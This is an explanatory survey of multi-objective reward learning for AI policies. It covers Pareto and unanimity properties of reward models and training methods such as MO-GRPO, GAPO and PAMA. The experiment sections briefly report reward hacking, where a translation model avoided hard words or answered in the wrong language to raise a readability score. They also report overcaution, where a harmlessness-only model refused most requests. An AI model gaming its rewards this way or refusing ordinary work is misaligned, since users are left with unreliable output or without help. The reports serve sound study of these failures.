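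With three objectives, policies found with nearly equal weights are Pareto optimal. For more uneven weights the guarantee is only approximate, and another policy could be better on every objective by up to a quarter of the largest range of any objective. With four or more objectives, Drago and colleagues guarantee Pareto optimality only when the weights are nearly equal.

Drago and colleagues illustrate the theory with a simulated rater. An agent moves around a five-by-five grid for 20 steps, with rewards for reaching a target in the bottom-right corner and for staying near the top row. In some runs, a third objective is to avoid two obstacles. They recorded 2,000 journeys, sampled 5,000 pairs and had the rater label them, then repeated the process ten times.

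With two objectives, the average learned reward for the target was almost exactly right, and the reward for the top row had the right pattern apart from a constant. With three objectives, the other two rewards included part of the obstacle penalty, and the top-row reward was positive at the target. The theory predicts this, but the simulated rater followed the same formula that the researchers were fitting, so the experiment doesn't show whether people use the "incomparable" label in this way.

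### Does one reward respect unanimity?

The parts can also be several raters or written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Developers often pool the labels and train one reward on them. That reward ranks every pair, as an aggregator does, but standard training doesn't guarantee that it preserves every unanimous preference.

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved this for linear rewards, which are weighted sums of an output's features. Their theorem covers a wide class of convex losses, including the Bradley-Terry loss. In a version of their example, three raters compare answers that have two features, say detail and accuracy, each measured relative to answer C. Two raters judge an answer by the sum of its detail and accuracy, and the third cares only about having less detail.

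| Answer | Detail | Accuracy | Score for the first two raters | Score for the third rater | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.47 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Near-copy of C | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.005 |

The learned rewards are fitted to three raters' comparisons of answers A, B and C. The first two raters rank A above B and B above C, and the third ranks them in reverse. The raters therefore split two to one on every pair, and the best fit spaces the rewards evenly. The answers are evenly spaced in detail but not in accuracy, so the fit gives accuracy no weight.

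If we add a near-copy of each answer to the data, and the copies are close enough to the originals, the best fit hardly changes. All three raters prefer the near-copy of C to C because the copy is slightly more accurate and slightly less detailed, but the copy has a lower reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the reward also fails to follow the majority, even though a linear reward could.

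Earlier work, recounted by Ge and colleagues, showed that Bradley-Terry respects unanimity if the model can give each answer any reward at all. It can fail to do so when the same few weights determine the reward of every answer. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) compares this to a limited budget. When raters disagree about a pair of answers, a large gap between the two rewards fits some of the raters badly, which limits the size of the weights. Training then uses the weights mainly for comparisons that are common or involve large differences, so a unanimous preference between two very similar answers has little influence.

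Ge and colleagues also show that a linear rule can't guarantee respect for unanimous preferences if it uses only the majority's choice for each pair. Their remedy, Leximax Copeland subject to PO (Pareto optimality), fills a ranking from the top. For each place, it tries the remaining answers in order of how many others they beat by majority, and picks the first that some linear reward could put there while respecting every unanimous preference. The resulting ranking also matches all the majority's choices whenever a linear reward can. But the method assumes each rater's own ranking fits a linear reward.

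Unanimity can still fail with a more flexible reward model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, even with two features and three raters. Their example for degree 3 uses 14 answers. Twelve of them determine the whole polynomial, so the model can't rank the last two as everyone wants. A similar argument works for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights.

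Changing the comparison data may work better. Hollender and Kraiczy show that, under some further assumptions, linear rewards satisfy unanimity if the differences between compared options are all equally large and cover every direction in the feature space evenly. The rewards can still contradict the majority's preferences. Real comparison data is unlikely to be that balanced, but developers could choose or reweight pairs to bring it closer. Hollender and Kraiczy think unanimity matters most when the voters are a few written principles, since a large group of raters will seldom all agree.

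Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop the assumption that each rater's ranking fits a linear reward. They report that the proof by Ge and colleagues contains an incorrect value, but that the theorem still holds once it is corrected. Their method adds a separate adjustment to each answer's linear reward and keeps the total adjustment as small as possible. For example, if three answers have a single feature with values of 0, 1 and 2, no linear reward can rank the middle one first. If their linear rewards are also 0, 1 and 2, adding 1.001 to the middle answer's reward raises it to 2.001 and puts that answer first.

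Such adjustments can make the rewards respect every unanimous preference in the data, but they don't help with new answers. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore propose a second method that also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. On the Machine Deliberation dataset, which records each rater's labels separately, the resulting linear reward violated 16 per cent fewer unanimous and majority preferences than a linear Bradley-Terry reward. The improvement is modest, and a test of linear rewards doesn't show how often larger reward models make the same mistakes.

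Nasipuri and colleagues also describe work by Xiao and colleagues (2025), who weight the Bradley-Terry loss by what the majority prefers. The weighted loss respects both unanimity and the majority, but only when the model can assign any reward to each answer.

### Asking about each objective separately

A developer can avoid combining the objectives by asking raters about each one separately. Drago and colleagues cite Dai and colleagues (2024), who collected separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. Other researchers have asked for ratings of several attributes or for feedback on different kinds of error. In the driving example, the rater would say that the first drive was faster and the second safer. The label "incomparable" would show only that the objectives conflict.

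Asking about each objective separately also removes the confusion that arises with three or more objectives, because each reward has its own labels. Each reward can be trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. However, the rater has to answer more questions and must be able to judge safety without being influenced by speed.

Another approach, used by Mu, Luan and Jia (2025) in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, is to show the rater two outputs with a weight for each objective and ask which is better under those weights. If speed has a weight of 30 per cent and safety 70 per cent, the first drive's gain of 5 in speed and loss of 4 in safety come to 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 4 = −1.3, so the rater should choose the second drive. The first drive becomes the better choice when the weight on speed rises above about 44 per cent. Asking about the same pair under several weights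 can therefore show how large the gain is compared with the loss, which a single "incomparable" label can't.

Mu and colleagues prove that such preferences can lead to policies across the whole range of efficient trade-offs that weighted totals can reach. They report that their method performed about as well on standard tasks as one trained on the true rewards, and better on an energy-management task and a driving task. They use the same label for pairs that are equally good and pairs that the rater can't judge. Drago and colleagues object that the approach is demanding for raters, who must know how much better one output is than the other on each objective before they can apply the weights.

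| Method | What the rater decides | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Which output is better overall | Whether the objectives conflict |
| Four labels | Whether one output is better, or they are equal or incomparable | Which objective is which, and with three or more, what each one rewards |
| Separate labels | Which output is better on each objective | How much one objective matters compared with another |
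| Stated weights | Which output is better under given weights | Whether the rater can apply the weights accurately |

Separate labels don't guarantee that each reward is correct, either. Hollender and Kraiczy give an example in which a linear reward trained on a single voter reverses one of that voter's preferences because training limits the size of the weights. Suppose a rater judges only safety, and scores each answer by adding half of its first feature to all of its second. Three answers have feature values of (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.01), so the rater slightly prefers the third to the second. If the squares of the weights must add to 1, the best fit puts almost all the weight on the first feature, because that separates the first answer most clearly from the other two. The third answer then gets a lower reward than the second.

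The separate rewards may not be on comparable scales. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward difference of 1 means that the rater picks the better output 73 per cent of the time. If a rater judges speed more consistently than safety, the speed reward will therefore show larger differences, even if safety matters more to the rater. Adding the two rewards would then give speed too much weight. The ranking on each objective can still be right, so a developer can still check whether one output is better on both.

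## Training one AI policy on several reward signals

Once a developer has a separate reward for each objective, they train one policy on all of them. A chatbot might have one reward for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Both rewards score the same responses, much as Clara and David judge the same land. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) writes the problem as one policy with a list of expected returns. Each return is the policy's average score on one reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model.

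### Which results carry over

The efficiency test applies directly, so a policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy raises one return without lowering another. The policy can also be guaranteed to do no worse than a baseline on any return. The baseline was the equal share in the inheritance examples, and here it can be the model before training.

The two baselines have different justifications. Siblings have equal claims to an estate, so each has a reason to insist on the equal share, but nobody has a similar claim to the original model's behaviour. If that model often gives dangerous advice, a policy that does so slightly less often can meet the guarantee and still be unacceptable.

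Envy-freeness and egalitarian equivalence don't apply to a single policy, because there is only one recipient. They would apply if several AI agents had to divide computing time and memory. Suppose one agent has two rewards that weight these resources as Eva and Finn value land, and two other agents have one reward each, one matching Hugo's tastes and the other Grace's. Then no efficient division is unanimously envy-free.

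Fair division can be easier among users who share a chatbot. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes how developers can train a single policy that takes a list of weights as an input, so that each user can choose how much helpfulness matters relative to brevity. If computing power is plentiful, one user's choice doesn't reduce what others can have. All users choose from the same menu, so a user with one ranking who picks their favourite setting envies nobody, for the same reason as in Foley's market.

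The proof that an efficient allocation with the guarantee exists also works for policies, as long as the set of policies is compact and returns vary continuously with the policy. Both conditions hold if the model assigns probabilities to finitely many responses for each of finitely many prompts, and the original model gives every response a positive probability. A network whose parameters could grow without limit might approach a best policy without ever reaching it. But on a real computer the parameters can take only finitely many values, so a best policy exists.

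Finding that policy is harder than proving it exists. The proof compares all candidate policies, whereas training makes small changes and may stop at a policy that is better only than similar ones. The guarantee also applies to the learned rewards, which may contain errors. Mu and colleagues prove that training on learned rewards is equivalent to finding the best policy for the true preferences, but their proof assumes that the learned rewards match those preferences perfectly. Some methods for choosing a policy also depend on convexity, although the policy's existence does not.

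A reward may also not represent anybody's preference. Developers sometimes add a reward for keeping responses to a certain length because another reward favours long ones. Overruling the length reward wrongs nobody, unlike overruling David. A developer therefore has good reason to protect a reward that represents safety, but can change or drop one that only corrects another reward.

### Mixing policies

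Suppose the original model returns 1 on each of two rewards, and training can produce three policies.

| Policy | First reward | Second reward | At least 1 on both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.8 | No |
| B | 1.2 | 1.5 | Yes |
| C | 0.9 | 3 | No |
| Even mix of A and C | 1.95 | 1.9 | Yes, on average |

Only B meets the guarantee on its own. But if the system tosses a coin before each conversation to choose between A and C, its expected returns are higher than B's on both rewards. Using A in anywhere from 5 to 91 per cent of conversations, and C in the rest, meets the guarantee, and using A in 15 to 68 per cent also beats B on both rewards. The penalty for moving away from the original model doesn't undermine this, because a mix's penalty is never more than the average of its components' penalties.

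The guarantee holds only on average, since every conversation uses either A or C and each falls short on one reward. If the second reward measures safety, about half the users get a policy that is less safe than the original model. A developer who wants to protect each user would have to apply the guarantee to every conversation, which rules out this mix.

Mixing also affects how much a developer loses by maximising a weighted sum of the returns. A has the highest weighted sum if the weight on the first reward is above about 51 per cent, and C does if it is below that. No weights select B, although B is efficient when the three policies are the only options. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that a weighted sum can miss efficient policies in this way wherever the set of efficient returns curves inwards. When the developer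 can mix policies, B is no longer efficient, so the developer loses nothing by missing it.

But a weighted sum doesn't reliably find a good mix either. At the one weight where A and C have the same total, so does every mix of them. At any other weight, A or C alone has the highest total, and both violate the guarantee.

### What to maximise

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) describes a weighted sum as the standard approach to training on several rewards. If all the weights are positive and training finds the highest total, the policy is Pareto optimal, as in the existence proof. *Which Preferences to Train On?* points out that the policy may not be Pareto optimal when a weight is zero. With no weight on safety, for example, training might return a policy even though another is equally helpful and safer. A developer who wants a separate model for each set of weights also needs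 a new training run for each one.

The developer can also use constraints, maximising one return while requiring the others to stay above a minimum. Safe RLHF, a method by Dai and colleagues, maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on harm.

The developer could instead maximise the smallest gain over the baseline, or the Nash product of the gains. It could also maximise the generalised Gini welfare function, which sorts the returns from lowest to highest and gives the largest weight to the lowest. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) uses this function and describes its special cases. Putting all the weight on the lowest return gives the worst-case objective, and equal weights give an ordinary sum. If each weight is far larger than the next, the result approaches leximin.

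The next table shows what each objective selects from all the mixes of A, B and C.

| Objective | Share of A | Share of C | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | 0% | 100% | 0.90 | 3.00 |
| First reward, with the second at least 1 | 91% | 9% | 2.81 | 1.00 |
| Smallest gain over the baseline | 49% | 51% | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| Nash product of the gains | 48% | 52% | 1.90 | 1.95 |
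| Gini with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 | 49% | 51% | 1.93 | 1.93 |

The constraint meets the guarantee but gives nearly all the gain to the first reward. Maximising the smallest gain also meets the guarantee, as leximin did for the two couples. Maximising the Nash product meets it too if the developer considers only policies at least as good as the baseline on every reward.

The Gini function meets the guarantee in this example but not in every case. If the only choices were A and the original model, A would score 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.24 and the original model would score 1. The Gini function would therefore select A, although A's second return is below the baseline.

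Like leximin, the worst-case objective depends on the scales of the rewards. If the developer multiplies all gains and losses on the second reward by ten, the objective selects a mix that returns 2.65 and 1.17 on the original scales.

### Updates that raise every reward

At each step of training, a developer can also look for a small change to the model's parameters that raises the return on every reward. The gradient for each reward is the direction of change that raises its return fastest. The effect of any small change on that return is proportional to the dot product of the change and the gradient.

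Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradients for its two rewards are (4, 0) and (−1, 1). Adding them gives the update (3, 1). The update's dot product is 12 with the first gradient and −2 with the second, so the update raises the first reward and lowers the second.

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm, which Jean-Antoine Désidéri proposed, instead uses the shortest weighted average of the gradients:

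minimise ‖α₁*g*₁ + … + α*ₙgₙ*‖², with every α*ᵢ* ≥ 0 and α₁ + … + α*ₙ* = 1,

where *gᵢ* is the gradient for reward *i*. If the first gradient in the example has weight α, the average is (5α − 1, 1 − α). Its squared length is smallest when α is 3/13, which gives the update (0.154, 0.769). The dot product with each gradient is 0.615, so both returns rise.

To see why this works in general, let *d* be the shortest average. If the dot product of *d* with some gradient were less than the squared length of *d*, moving *d* slightly towards that gradient would shorten it. Since *d* is the shortest average, every return must rise at a rate of at least the squared length of *d*.

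If the shortest average is zero, no direction raises every return. Such a direction would have a positive dot product with every gradient, and so with their weighted average, but that average is zero. A policy with this property is called Pareto stationary.

This resembles the two couples' trades, which start from the equal split. If the developer starts from the baseline, uses exact gradients and takes small enough steps, no return ever falls below its baseline value. In practice, developers estimate gradients from samples, so some steps will lower a return.

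Like the range test for trades, the method can miss a gain from a large change. A policy can be Pareto stationary because one return is flat at that point, even if that return is at its lowest possible value. When the returns vary smoothly, Pareto stationarity is necessary for Pareto optimality but not sufficient.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* that the shortest average raises every return at the same rate when all the weights are positive, so a reward already close to its maximum can limit how fast the others improve. Their method, GAPO, divides each gradient by a power *p* of its length before finding the shortest average. Rewards with longer gradients, which may have more room to improve, then rise faster.

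| Update | Direction | Rate for the first reward | Rate for the second reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (3, 1) | 12 | −2 |
| Shortest average | (0.154, 0.769) | 0.615 | 0.615 |
| GAPO with *p* = 1 | (0.146, 0.354) | 0.586 | 0.207 |

With *p* = 2, the first return would rise eight times as fast as the second.

Li and colleagues also propose a version called P-GAPO, which scales every gradient to the same length and adds them up using weights the user chooses. Some weights break unanimity. In the example, a weight of 80 per cent on the first reward gives the direction (0.659, 0.141), which lowers the second return. Both returns rise only if that weight is below about 59 per cent.

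Language models have billions of parameters, so storing a full gradient for every reward takes a lot of memory. Li and colleagues therefore use only the last layer's gradients. An update that improves every reward when only the last layer changes may not do so when the other layers change too, so the mathematical guarantee doesn't strictly cover the method they tested.

*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) introduces PAMA, a method that uses each reward's advantage instead of comparing gradients. The advantage measures how much better an output was than expected. PAMA treats negative advantages as zero and then finds the weighted average closest to zero, which is the smallest advantage.

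This formula is a strict unanimity rule when applied to a single output. An output with advantages of 0.5 and 0.2 counts as 0.2, while one with advantages of 0.5 and −0.3 counts as zero. Training therefore reinforces only outputs that are better than expected on every reward. The policy would learn nothing from outputs that do very well on one reward and slightly worse than expected on another, even though a mix of such outputs might do better than expected on both.

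He and Maghsudi estimate that for ten rewards and ten billion parameters, combining the gradients would take about a trillion operations, while their formula takes about ten. They prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto stationary point, which they describe as one where no objective can improve without harming another. That description fits Pareto optimality, a stronger condition. The proof also applies to the objective without negative advantages, so it doesn't show that the policy is stationary for the original rewards.

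### Fair policies in simulated environments

Siddique and colleagues train sets of policies, one for each weighting of the objectives, and use the Gini function to keep the returns balanced. They argue that two kinds of flexibility can help.

A policy that chooses randomly among actions can match the score of any fixed choice of actions on the Gini function, and can sometimes score higher, as the mix of A and C does.

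Whether the agent remembers its past rewards also matters. Suppose it has already earned 10 on one objective and 0 on another, and can now add either (0, 10) or (5, 5). With weights of 0.8 on the lower return and 0.2 on the higher, an agent that ignores the past scores these options at 2 and 5 and picks the second. An agent that remembers its earlier rewards compares the totals, (10, 10) and (15, 5), which score 10 and 7, and picks the first.

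Siddique and colleagues also state that a policy with the highest Gini score can always be found among those that maximise some weighted sum. This is true when policies can be mixed, but not in general. If a developer had to choose A, B or C without mixing, and put 0.9 of the weight on the lower return, the Gini scores would be 1.02, 1.23 and 1.11. B would score highest, although no weighted sum selects it.

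The experiments cover three simulated tasks. In one, an agent manages sea otters and the abalones they eat, and each species' population density is a reward. In another, it collects gold, gems and stones on a grid. In the third, it chooses advertisements for seven products. Siddique and colleagues compared three versions of their method with three existing methods, PCN, GPI-LS and Envelope, and ran each one five times.

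One measure was hypervolume, which grows when a set of policies achieves higher returns or covers a wider range of trade-offs. The table compares the version that uses both randomness and memory with the best existing method on each task. The ± figures show the variation between runs.

| Task | New method | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|
| Two species (tens of thousands) | 2.91 ± 0.20 | 2.82 ± 0.03 |
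| Three resources (hundreds of thousands) | 24.40 ± 2.22 | 17.51 ± 3.73 |
| Seven products (billions) | 10.62 ± 2.45 | 10.55 ± 1.96 |

Only the improvement on the resource task is large compared with the variation between runs. The new methods also had the highest Gini scores on all three tasks, but that is less surprising because only they trained to maximise the Gini function.

The species task gives the clearest evidence about the individual rewards. With weights that the agent hadn't seen in training, the new methods kept the two populations more balanced than Envelope did, though a more balanced result can still be worse for one species. The experiments compare learning methods with one another, not with a starting policy, so they don't show whether every reward would stay above a baseline.

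### When one reward drowns out another

Many developers train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. When there are several rewards, the usual version adds them up for each response, subtracts the group's average total and divides by the standard deviation of the totals.

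Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, show that when rewards are added together, the one whose scores vary most dominates the training signal. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the training signal are about 0.20 and 0.98. MO-GRPO divides each reward by its standard deviation before adding them, which makes both correlations about 0.71.

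Ichihara and colleagues tested this by training three small language models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. GPT-4o mini, a separate model, then compared each trained model's translations with those of the original model.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | |
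| Sarashina | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | |
| Qwen | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| Qwen | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |
| Llama | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | |
| Llama | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

To two decimal places, MO-GRPO kept both rewards at or above the baseline for all three models, while GRPO lowered accuracy every time. MO-GRPO isn't a Pareto improvement over GRPO, because its readability was always lower. But much of GRPO's readability gain with Llama was worthless, because the model had learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and in one example answered in English.

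The same thing happened when Llama translated into Chinese. After GRPO, 69 per cent of its outputs weren't in Chinese, compared with 15 per cent for the original model and 6 per cent after MO-GRPO. Ichihara and colleagues then added a large penalty for using the wrong language, which reduced the figures to about 1 per cent for GRPO and 0.6 per cent for MO-GRPO. Both methods then beat the original model on accuracy and readability. Correcting the faulty reward removed most of the difference between the two methods.

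In a third test, the models followed general instructions, with one reward for quality and another for staying close to a reference length. GRPO raised Qwen's quality score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO raised Qwen's length score to 0.44 but lowered its quality score slightly, to 5.51. For Llama, MO-GRPO raised quality from 5.26 to 5.28 and left the length score at 0.42.

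Ichihara and colleagues argue that staying close to the original model is the right outcome when the rewards conflict. But staying close may miss a gain, just as keeping the equal split may. The experiment doesn't show whether some other policy would have raised both rewards.

MO-GRPO divides each reward by its standard deviation within the group. This removes the need to choose a scale for each reward, but it makes the comparison between two responses depend on the rest of the group. Suppose response A scores 2 on the first reward and 0 on the second, and response B scores 0 and 1. If a third response scores 0 and 10, the second reward has a large standard deviation, so the division shrinks B's advantage on that reward and MO-GRPO ranks A above B. If the third response scores 10 and 0 instead, MO-GRPO ranks B above A. MO-GRPO therefore violates the independence condition in Arrow's theorem,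 although it always ranks one response above another if it scores higher on every reward.

Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights may be wrong when one reward matters more than another, such as safety over style. They also used automatic judges instead of people, and their language tasks had at most two rewards.

*GDPO* (2026) also scales each reward separately, then rescales the combined signal across the batch so that it doesn't grow with the number of rewards. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that the method prevents different combinations of rewards from producing the same training signal.

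Suppose a model writes two responses, each of which can earn one point for correct formatting and one for a correct answer. If the first response earns nothing, GRPO gives the two responses signals of −1 and 1 whether the second earns one point or both. Scaling the rewards separately gives the second response a signal of 1 if it earns one point and 2 if it earns both. *GDPO* reports better progress than GRPO on both formatting and correctness in a task where a model had to call software tools.

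### Helpfulness and harmlessness

Li and colleagues tested GAPO on Mistral-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters, using one reward for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The table gives the average scores on test prompts from the dataset they used for training.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 |
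| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 |
| Weighted sum with adjusted weights | 6.93 | 6.08 |
| Shortest average of the gradients | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| GAPO with *p* = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 |
| GAPO with *p* = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 |

Every method that used both rewards beat the original model on both. GAPO with either value of *p* also beat the other three methods that used both rewards, again on both. The two versions of GAPO are incomparable, since one is more helpful and the other more harmless.

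Safe RLHF hardly changed the harmlessness score. The method requires the model to stay within a limit on harm but gives it no reason to go further. Li and colleagues suspect that the original model was already close to meeting this limit, so the method soon put little weight on reducing harm.

These figures also show that mixing doesn't always help. An even mix of the two models each trained on one reward would score 1.16 for helpfulness and 0.64 for harmlessness, below the original model on both. No other mix matches the original model on both. Each model had lost far more on the reward it wasn't trained on than A or C did in the earlier example, partly because the model trained only for harmlessness refused most requests.

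On prompts from a second dataset, which Li and colleagues didn't use for training, GAPO with *p* = 1 raised helpfulness from 5.75 to 12.56 and harmlessness from 5.25 to 9.82. The model trained only for helpfulness scored lower on helpfulness, at 9.44, which illustrates how far real training can be from the global optimum in the existence proof.

The scores come from the same reward models that Li and colleagues used in training, so a policy that had learned to exploit errors in them would also score well. As a separate check, they asked GPT-4o to judge answers to 129 ordinary prompts for helpfulness and answers to 83 adversarial prompts for harmlessness. GAPO with *p* = 1 did better than Safe RLHF, clearly better than GAPO with *p* = 2, and about as well as the models that specialised in one reward.

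The results are less one-sided when users choose the weights. P-GAPO usually outperformed a weighted sum of rewards with weights of 40 and 60 per cent, but did slightly worse with weights of 20 and 80 per cent. Both methods beat Rewarded Soups, which averages the parameters of the two specialised models. Averaging parameters differs from tossing a coin between two policies because the averaged network may behave unlike either.

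He and Maghsudi tested PAMA on three language models and compared it with a fixed weighted sum and a less computationally demanding version of the shortest-average method. They report the results as training curves.

| Model | Rewards | PAMA | Fixed weighted sum | Cheaper shortest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 125 million parameters | Positive film reviews; length | Highest on both | Small gains in length; lower on sentiment | No better than the weighted sum |
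| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion parameters | Humour; length | Large gains on both | Gained length, with little humour | Lost on both |
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion parameters | Harmlessness; length | Steady gains on both | Lower harmlessness; little progress on length | Unstable on both |

PAMA was the only method that clearly improved both rewards for every model. But all three tests used length as one of the rewards, and a longer answer isn't necessarily better. The improvements are therefore evidence that the algorithm works, but only weak evidence that people would prefer the results.

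### Testing the fair-division theorems

None of these experiments tests the fair-division theorems. Each policy is a single outcome for one recipient, so no recipient can envy another. Siddique and colleagues distinguish their approach from work on envy-freeness and proportionality.

The experiments with language models come closest to testing the guarantee against a baseline, since their tables often include the original model. But they can't confirm or refute the existence theorem. If a method lowers one reward, training may have missed a better policy. Raising every reward shows that the guarantee is achievable in that case, but not that the policy is efficient.

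A direct test would need several AI agents dividing limited resources, at least one of them trained on conflicting rewards. Researchers could measure how each reward depends on computing time and memory, then check whether any of an agent's rewards would be higher with another agent's share of an efficient division. They could also compare a leximin market with an ordinary one. They would first need to check whether the theorems' assumptions hold, because performance may jump when an agent has enough memory to load a larger model. An agent might then do badly with either of two mixed bundles and well with a more extreme one, which would violate the convexity that the leximin theorem requires.
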